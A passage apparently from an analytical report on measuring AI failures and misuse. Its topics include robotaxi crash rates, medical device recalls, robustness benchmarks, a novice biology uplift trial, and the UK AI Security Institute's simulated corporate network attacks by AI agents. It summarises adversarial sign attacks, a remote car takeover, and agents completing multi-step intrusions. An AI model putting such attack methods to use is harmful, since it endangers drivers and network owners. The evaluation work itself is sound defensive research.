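The human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. They should be included when measuring whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer, because they drive on those roads. But a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter benchmark that includes only drivers who are also careful and sober. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

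Some of the difference in injury crashes might have nothing to do with how robotaxis drive, because an empty one has no occupant to injure. Waymo has a good answer to most of this objection. It says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Waymo's comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi. For example, if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the van behind swerves round it and hits a cyclist, the crash isn't counted. Waymo has to exclude these crashes because police data on human drivers don't count untouched vehicles either. But if robotaxis cause more crashes of this kind than people do, the comparison won't show it.

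People crash more often late at night, but the mileage data are yearly averages, so the researchers also can't adjust for the hours when robotaxis are busiest. Depending on those hours, Waymo could look better or worse than it should.

### Who has checked the figures

The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The robotaxis did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types examined. They had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%, and the reduction is still 96% after almost five times as many miles. The overall result has also been steady, with Waymo (2026) reporting 94% fewer serious crashes after about 220 million miles. Results this consistent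 are unlikely to be luck, but they could still reflect a mistake in the method, which would be repeated in each analysis.

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies it took part in. Critics want more independent evaluation, according to Quartz, which relayed a Los Angeles Times report in July 2026. According to the same report, severe crashes are rare and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

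Outsiders can check the crash data because Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, which publishes them, and the company lets anyone download the list of crashes it used. The mileage is harder to verify because, as Kusano and colleagues note, Waymo supplies it. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 10%, every crash rate would come out about 9% too low, so only a very large error could account for a difference of 95%.

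Insurance claims are another measure of harm. A study of 3.8 million robotaxi miles, led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles also compared the robotaxis with recent car models, whose drivers make fewer claims than average. The robotaxis had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the advantage. Because an insurer pays a third party's claim when its own customer is liable, these figures come closer to measuring fault than Waymo's crash counts do. However, Swiss Re worked with Waymo, so the studies don't fully satisfy the critics.

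### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo reports fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. It says it does this because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

Suppose that deaths occur independently of one another, at an average rate of $R$ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives $M$ miles without a death is then $e^{-RM}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $R$, the fleet needs to have driven so far without a death that a rate of $R$ would have allowed this no more than 5% of the time:

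$$e^{-RM} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad M \ge \frac{\ln 20}{R} \approx \frac{3}{R}.$$

A self-driving fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent American average. This figure comes from the statistical "rule of three", which divides 3 by the death rate per mile (3 ÷ 0.000000012).

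Waymo's cars have passed that distance, but the formula holds only if nobody has died. After one death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles to show the same thing, and after two, about 525 million. Anywhere from none to all three of Waymo's serious crashes could have been fatal. A fleet with one death in 271 million miles might well be far safer than human drivers, but its record wouldn't yet prove that at this level of confidence.

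The national average is also a poor benchmark for city robotaxis because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, while Waymo's method counts vehicles involved. A proper comparison would use the rate of vehicles in fatal crashes on the same kinds of street. Waymo has published such benchmarks and says it will use them later. Its cars added about 50 million miles to their total between March and June 2026. At that pace, the total would reach 500 million miles in the second half of 2027.

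The same formula can be used to check the zeros in Waymo's tables. Its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. The formula gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 8.6, or about 0.35 serious crashes per million miles. That is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so a fleet that drives worse than people could also have had no serious crashes over that distance. In Los Angeles, where the cars drove 67.1 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit is about 0.045 against a benchmark of 0.15, so the advantage there is real.

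Software updates make safety harder to measure. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, as researchers commonly do with older safety technology. If it installed a new version in every car and had no serious crashes, about 14 million miles would be enough to show that the version beats the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The fleet drives that far in a month. Showing that the new version is no worse than the old one, at 0.01, would take about 300 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it several times by then. An update could triple the rate of serious crashes, and the crash count might not reveal it for months. Engineers therefore need faster signals, such as simulations, near misses and complaints from schools about how the cars behave around their buses.

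### Rescue robots

Dietterich was also thinking of rescue robots in 2015, but the evidence on them is much older and more limited. Most of it comes from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, computer scientists at the University of South Florida, who began counting failures in the early 2000s.

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. On average, a robot worked for 8 hours before something failed. It was available for use less than half the time. Engineers define availability as

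$$A = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{time out of action}}.$$

If the time between failures and the time out of action are measured in the same kind of hours, an availability below 50% means that a failed robot was out of action for more than 8 hours on average. A rescue team would then have needed at least two robots to keep one working. If failures were equally likely at any moment, a robot would have had a 78% chance of completing a two-hour search without failing and a 37% chance of completing an eight-hour shift.

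*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 robot models used for urban search and rescue or by the military, including one study of the response to the attack on the World Trade Center. Among robots that worked in the field, the vehicle caused 42% of the failures and the control system 29%. But in one study, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts with which a robot moves or acts on things, and in another, 54% were in the control system. Many robots had unstable controls or a design that suited only a narrow range of conditions. Others lost their wireless connection or had too little bandwidth to send their operators usable video.

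Across the ten studies, the average time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours. Part of that range comes from disagreement about what counts as a failure (Carlson, 2004, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*). If a robot's tracks jam and its operator frees them by driving backwards, one researcher might record a failure and another might not. Carlson classified 44 failures from 13 studies, including operator errors. Slips, such as pressing the wrong button, were more common than mistakes, in which someone carries out the wrong plan. In two of her sources, people could repair about two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's work until someone repaired it.

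These figures are more than 20 years old, so they can't show how often a robot built in 2026 breaks down. They also have little to do with the "enormously complex algorithms" that worried Dietterich. Poor video mattered so much because a person was steering, and a jammed track is a mechanical fault. With more capable software, a robot that can find its own way doesn't have to stop when the video cuts out, but it can misjudge a staircase that a human operator would have recognised.

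The harm from a breakdown also depends on where it happens. A robot that stops in an empty corridor delays the rescuers, but one that stops in the only tunnel to a survivor may block the people who come after it.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Most help doctors read scans. Nobody publishes the number of times they are used, so researchers have studied recalls instead. In the United States, a recall can mean that the manufacturer removes a product from the market, or that it corrects the product, for example with new software, while hospitals keep using it.

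*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. A quarter of these recalls came within 263 days of authorisation, half within 458 days and three-quarters within 1,092 days. Many of the devices were new when the study ended, so some will have had recalls since.

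The share of devices with a recall depends on how researchers search the records. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). They report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the figure for all devices that took the same route to market. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices; 96.6% of the devices got through their first year without a recall, and 91.8% got through five years.

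The FDA's 510(k) process lets a manufacturer sell a device without first testing it on patients if the manufacturer shows that it is similar enough to one already on sale. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance.

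Ren and colleagues highlight missing information about clinical studies as a risk factor for recall, but their statistical model supports this more weakly than their summary suggests. They estimate a 39% higher risk, with an interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. They treat a factor as raising the risk if the model gives that at least an 80% probability, which is a lenient test. The sample came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), in which Windecker, Baj and colleagues found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Only four of the 13 gave details of the study design, so the existence of a study is little guarantee of its quality.

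### Why manufacturers recalled them

Ren and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that problems with use most often triggered recalls. They looked up the problems reported for each device in an American database of adverse events and in European safety notices. For 31 devices, at least one report described a problem with use, and 12 of those devices had a recall. But the reported problem may not have caused the recall. For example, a hospital may have complained that staff misunderstood the display, while the manufacturer recalled the device over a faulty battery. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no reports or notices in either source.

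The manufacturers' own explanations differ. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the official causes of 162 recalls of AI devices with those of 43,100 recalls of other devices that reached the market by the same route.

| Official cause | AI devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
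| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 11% |
| User error | 1% | 1% |

A manufacturer has some reason to blame users before its own software, so the 1% for user error is surprisingly low. Some problems with use may still be missing from the official causes, because an engineer can describe a confusing display as a software design fault.

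"Software design" is a broad category too, covering both a trained model that misses tumours and ordinary code that attaches a scan to the wrong patient's file. Chen and colleagues found that software design accounted for 32% of recalls among medical devices with any kind of software, not far below the 42% for AI devices. Much of the difference between AI devices and other devices therefore comes from the fact that AI devices contain software.

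Ren and colleagues found evidence that many recalls may have little to do with AI. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. This was the strongest association in the researchers' model. An AI system inside an ultrasound machine depends on the machine's cables and power supply, and a fault in either can lead to a recall.

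Lee and colleagues classed 109 of the 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, which could mislead a doctor. Those recalls covered about 935,000 units. Another 44 recalls involved delays or lost functions. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

### Reports without a count of uses

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. The device had been on the market for about three years before that, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters. Since the change, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. One surgeon reportedly punctured the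 base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both are suing and blame the system's AI.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought the TruDi system in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and the FDA doesn't intend its reports to establish causes.

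The rise from eight reports to at least 100 doesn't show how often the system failed, because it doesn't account for the number of operations. Reports per operation would have stayed about the same if surgeons used the system in 12 or 13 times as many operations after the change, but risen about sixfold if they used it in only twice as many. The company or its hospitals could settle this by publishing how many operations there were before and after the change. Even then, a higher rate might partly reflect surgeons reporting more problems after hearing of others.

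For medical AI, too, a review of the evidence on harm found no single estimate based on a count of uses (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026, *From model failure to system harm*). In one set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm. That figure doesn't measure the risk to patients, because the reports leave out nearly all the successful uses.

Clinicians in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya had a language model to advise them, and reviewers later examined 1,469 consultations. The reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. In 67 of those cases the advice ended up in the final notes, so the clinicians had stopped it less than half the time. The reviewers also found 118 consultations in which a risk that existed beforehand had been fully dealt with.

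A later trial measured outcomes in 9,691 patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that treatment failed within 14 days about as often with the AI as without it (the difference was not significant), and that investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the AI. If about half of the patients had clinicians who used the AI, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 4,800, or roughly one serious event attributable to the AI per 1,600 patients. That is reassuring for a single consultation, but a clinic network with a million consultations a year could have about 600 such events and still be consistent with the trial.

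*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reviews research on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. It links 34 of them to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three of the cleared devices on results that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or a return to hospital.

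A system that does well in testing can also become less reliable over time. A model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally produced more false alarms over the years, and a smaller share of its warnings were correct. A hospital that tested such a model only before installing it would have missed the change.

### Comparing the three

| Setting | What researchers counted | Amount of use | Result |
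|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis, to June 2026 | Crashes, whoever was at fault | 271.3 million miles | 3 with serious injury or death, against about 58 for human drivers |
| Search-and-rescue and military robots, to 2005 | Breakdowns | Hours of operation | One every 6 to 20 hours |
| AI medical devices in the US, to August 2024 | Devices with a recall | Unknown | 43 of 903 |

At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have spent about 18 million hours on the road, or 6 million hours for each serious crash. That interval is hundreds of thousands of times longer than the one between failures for the robots of 2003, but it doesn't show how much more reliable the cars are, because the Waymo figure counts crashes that badly injured people and the robot figure counts machines that stopped. Waymo's cars also stop, but its crash table doesn't record how often. Recall counts are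 an even poorer measure of harm, because a manufacturer adds to the total by quickly correcting a small fault but not by ignoring a dangerous one.

The break-even formula for choosing between work on failure and work on attacks needs a failure rate, which is known only for the cars. Their low rate strengthens the case for spending more on security, at least on the roads that Waymo's data cover. Hospitals can't do the same calculation, so they have no good basis for saying whether failure is the larger or the smaller risk. They could estimate their failure rate by logging each use of a system and following up the patients. If 30,000 patients in a row had no serious injury from the AI, the rate of such injuries would be below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A busy hospital group could reach that number quickly, but it would have to look hard for injuries because, unlike a car crash, a misread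 scan may go unnoticed for a year.

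## Experiments on errors, attacks and help for wrongdoers

Researchers can deliberately cause errors and attacks and record what happens. For example, they can add fog to a photograph, put stickers on a road sign, or give a novice access to a laboratory and a chatbot. Because they know how many times they tried, they can calculate a success rate, which accident reports rarely allow. But they also chose how often the fog or the attacker would appear, so the rate doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

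### Fog and blur added to photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, one of the best-known tests of ordinary error. Hendrycks and Dietterich took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and used software to damage them in 15 ways, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur, electronic noise and the blockiness of a heavily compressed file. They applied each kind of damage at five levels of severity, which made 75 damaged versions of every photograph. They then used these images to test models trained only on clean photographs.

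They measured average performance. If $f$ is the model, $x$ a picture, $y$ its correct label and $c$ a kind of damage drawn from the set $C$ of common ones, then the model's robustness to corruption is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Researchers who study attacks usually measure the worst case instead:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the picture and $b$ limits its size. The average suits weather, and the minimum suits an attacker searching for a weakness. A model can have a high average and still fail every time against the worst change.

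Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, a model from 2012, with several later ones. ResNet-50, from 2015, got 23.9% of clean photographs wrong, while AlexNet got 43.5% wrong. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on damaged photographs, but that might only have reflected its better performance on clean ones. To find out, they subtracted each model's clean error rate from its error rate at each severity $s$, and divided the result by AlexNet's:

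$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_s - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

A score of 100% means that image damage such as fog or blur reduces a model's accuracy as much as it reduces AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a much better model developed three years after AlexNet, averaged 105%, so it still lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet did.

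They also tested models on short sequences in which a picture changed slightly from frame to frame. As an object grew or shrank, a smaller model, ResNet-18, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. At that rate, the label for the same object would change four or five times over 30 steps. Uber's software in Tempe had changed its label for a pedestrian in a similar way. The systems were different, so this test doesn't explain the crash, but it shows that unstable labels were a measurable weakness of image recognition in those years.

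Larger models usually lost less accuracy on damaged pictures. In a test on small pictures, a defence against deliberate attacks also reduced label changes under ordinary disturbances by about 41%, although other researchers had already found a way to defeat it. Work on attacks can therefore reduce errors even when it doesn't stop an attacker.

### What newer tests add

High scores on ImageNet-C have become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that recent models learn from huge, largely unfiltered collections of web pictures, which already include fog, blur and compression damage. A model may score well because it has seen such pictures before, so its score reveals little about how it would handle something new. They therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as covering an object with unrelated stickers or rebuilding a photograph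 out of tiny pictures. One large model sorted pictures into 16 categories with 99.8% accuracy when they were clean, but only 24.6% when they were covered in stickers.

People found the distortions difficult too. In a laboratory, 19 volunteers classified distorted pictures after seeing each for 2.5 seconds, and the best models matched or beat the best volunteers. This somewhat favours the models, because the researchers compared the best of 58 models with the best of only 19 people. Still, the result is a large change from 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich described supposedly superhuman classifiers as "decidedly subhuman".

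The models also made different mistakes from the volunteers. Models and people scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means that two observers' errors overlap only by chance and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pictures. This helps when a person checks a model's work, because the two are less likely to miss the same case. But it makes hazard analysis harder, because engineers can't find all of a model's weak points by asking what would confuse a human.

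In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to damage video clips of driving and daily life, then asked AI models multiple-choice questions about them. All 23 models they tested this way scored lower on the damaged clips than on the originals, by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) didn't always have smaller drops.

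He and colleagues also asked models about 572 clips of real driving, most of them in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 87.8% of the questions correctly. On the most basic questions about driving in rain, such as whether the car had stopped for a red light, it was right 85.3% of the time. These clips had no clear-weather versions, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with rain. The performance of general-purpose models on questions about recordings is also a poor guide to the performance of robotaxi software, which may use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

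The real clips did reveal a problem with artificial tests. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2, a model of similar size, on all four kinds of artificial weather but lost to it on all four kinds of real weather. A company that chose between them by their scores in artificial rain would have picked the one that did worse in real rain. The scenes and questions also differed between the artificial and real tests, so the weather may not be the whole explanation.

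Training on artificial damage raised one model's accuracy on the real clips from 76.7% to 81.1%. With more aggressive settings, however, longer training raised accuracy on artificial clips from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on real ones from 77.8% to 75.0%. An engineer who checked only the artificial clips would have thought the model was still improving.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Even a model that does very well on its own can fail when an ordinary person uses it. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It was the largest user study of language models for medical decisions by the general public, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

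The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They first gave the scenarios directly to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. The models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

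The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of the models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. People with a model identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. According to the updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), they chose the right action no more often than the comparison group and were worse at identifying conditions.

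The models could nearly always name a condition when they had the full scenario, so when people used them, most of the diagnostic errors came from the conversation. But the models alone chose the wrong action 43.7% of the time, and adding a person raised that by only about 12 percentage points. Asking patients better questions might therefore prevent much of the diagnostic error but leave many wrong decisions about when to go to hospital.

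The researchers studied about 30 conversations closely and found that people often gave incomplete or wrong information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two people described the same signs of bleeding on the brain. The one who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. A maker can expect frightened people to describe their symptoms badly, so for engineering purposes this counts as algorithmic failure even when the model's answer follows sensibly from what the person typed.

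Medical training may not be enough for doctors to benefit from a language model's help. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, access to a model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good model will improve a good doctor's diagnoses.

Bean and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the tools probably caused any difference between the groups. But the participants weren't ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or less carefully if they panicked. OpenAI, citing internal data, told reporters that its newer models answer health questions much better than the study's model, which it has since withdrawn. Better answers would help most with wrong choices about what action to take, but they can't fully make up for symptoms that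 a patient never mentions.

### The Jeep on the highway

To test an attack, a researcher plays the wrongdoer. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it. Greenberg had agreed to take part without knowing exactly what they would do. His article *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway* (Wired, 2015) describes how the car lost power in highway traffic near St. Louis. Miller and Valasek later disabled its brakes at low speed, and it slid into a ditch.

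Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days to correct their software and said it knew of no injuries from such an attack. The demonstration showed that someone could take over a car on sale to the public without touching it. Engineers still had no yearly probability of attack to put into the break-even calculation, because the demonstration couldn't show how likely a criminal was to try.

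The number of cars recalled mattered as much as the one that went into a ditch. If an attacker reached all 1.4 million vehicles and only one in a thousand crashed seriously, there would be 1,400 serious crashes.

Greenberg was driving the Jeep himself, so this wasn't an attack on an AI system. Driverless cars face the same danger because they also have connections to the outside world and computers that control the brakes. Greenberg could still steer, but an empty robotaxi would have had nobody to steer it.

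### Altered road signs

An attacker can also change what the car's cameras record without tampering with its computers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that image-recognition software would mistake it for another sign, though a person could still read it easily. The software made this mistake in every picture they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

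The researchers attacked a model they had trained themselves, and it didn't control a car. They showed that such attacks could work in the physical world despite changes in viewing distance and angle. They didn't show that any car on sale would drive past a stop sign, though people often cited their result as evidence that one would.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the missing test and presented it at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading car brands, all with a system that recognises signs for the driver. They then tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from these systems with three published attacks, including the one from 2018. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made five pairings of car and sign.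 With two versions of each attack, there were

$$5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30$$

combinations, and they tried each one three times.

The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when the attacks were used on models other than those they were developed against. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the 2018 attack.

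A real attacker would more likely test his method first and use the combination of car and method that works than pick both at random, so the average of 6.67% is less reassuring than it looks. For the owner of the vulnerable car, the 100% rate on stop signs may be more relevant. Hendrycks and Dietterich's two measures differ in the same way, since one uses an average and the other a minimum.

However, three attempts are very few. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a success rate as high as 63%. The failures are stronger evidence when pooled, because 84 consecutive attempts across many combinations failed.

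Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after recognising it for as little as a second. The sign stayed in memory until the car had driven past its location, even if no sign was in view for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work without interruption during the whole approach.

This memory can't be the full explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. The cars' recognition software may simply have differed from the models researchers used to develop the attacks. Memory also has a drawback. If a car briefly detects a sign that isn't there, it can keep that sign in memory until it passes the spot. The Uber and Cruise crashes gave engineers good reason to lengthen cars' memories, but they need to consider false signs when they do.

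The researchers ran the tests at 5 miles an hour on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and recorded what each car displayed to its driver. An attentive driver could read the sign and brake. The tests do not establish how often an altered sign would cause a crash in traffic. A single sign can affect only the cars that pass it, so $N$, the number of cars an attack reaches in the break-even formula, is far smaller than in a remote takeover like the one in the Jeep. A carmaker with a limited security budget should therefore probably protect its network connections first.

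### Novices in a biology laboratory

When a wrongdoer uses AI as a tool, the quantity to measure is uplift, or how much the AI adds to what they could do without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure uplift in skills that could help someone make a dangerous virus. They used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

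The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

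The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The difference is far too small to show whether the models helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

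The trial had so little power because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one task, growing human cells in culture, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but excluding people after random assignment can undo some of the balance it creates. The group with AI also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on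 average. More of its members than of the other group reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 the researchers tracked across four tasks.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility of no benefit. They ran this analysis after the main results were uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful result, because it makes a tenfold uplift for such novices with those models look very unlikely.

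The reasons for the small effect resemble what Bean and colleagues found with patients. The models did well on biology tests, but on one of the tasks they often made errors that a novice couldn't recognise. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the group without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

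Models' difficulty in drawing out what a confused user needs therefore harms patients, but it also holds back wrongdoers. If developers fix it, patients will get better advice, and a novice in a laboratory may get further too. Raji and colleagues argue that an AI system has to work before anyone can misuse it. Their argument fits laboratory work better than phishing, since an experiment with a wrong ingredient usually fails.

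The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways it may understate the danger. The participants were paid volunteers, while a determined group might work for years or include a trained biologist. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies founded. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

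Even a precise figure for uplift would leave out part of what determines the harm. If $n$ people a year try to do something dangerous, each has a chance $s$ of success, and a success does damage $d$ on average, the expected harm is

$$H = n \times s \times d.$$

A trial like this one estimates how AI changes $s$. In an invented example, ten people try each year and each has a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. An uplift of 1.4 raises it to 0.14. If the availability of AI also doubles the number of people who try, it rises to 0.28. The increase in attempts would then matter more than the uplift, and no laboratory trial can measure that increase.

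### Simulated attacks on a company network

In computer crime, a model can do much of the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", to measure how far an AI agent can get. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database by completing a chain of 32 steps across many computers. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an agent that doesn't reach the database still gets credit for its progress.

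*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by the institute's Folkerts and colleagues, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same limit on how much text each model could process, the average number of attack steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Letting a model process ten times as much text, which costs money but requires no skill from the person running it, improved its progress by up to 59%. The best single attempt completed 22 steps. The models did much worse on a simulated industrial control system, where the newest averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

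Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon broke the record on the company network. In April 2026, the institute reported that the model had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. Because the sample is small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Progress on such a chain can seem sudden, because an agent that becomes a few percentage points more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing to finishing often. If an agent completes each step with probability $q$, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability $q^{32}$. At 90% per step, it finishes about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.9% about 70%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. The same improvement in reliability also helps an honest company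 that wants an agent to carry out a long task.

The institute didn't compare people with and without AI, as Hong and colleagues did, so its results don't measure uplift directly. Expert criminals can already break into company networks, so an agent may mainly save them time. The uplift could be much larger for someone who couldn't complete the first few steps alone. The obstacles that limited the patients and the laboratory novices also matter less here, because the agent reads the results of its own actions and tries again, with no person in between to misunderstand its advice.

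The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff trying to stop the agent, and the agent lost nothing by setting off alarms. With a 30% chance on each independent attempt, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could fix the weakness before the attacker tries again. This is more likely at a bank with staff watching its systems day and night than at a small hospital, which may miss even repeated attempts.

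## Recorded cases of deliberate misuse

Evidence of misuse outside the laboratory comes from victims' complaints, surveys and companies that catch people misusing their models. This evidence covers far more people than any trial, but it includes only misuse that someone noticed and chose to report.

### The FBI's first figures on AI-related crime

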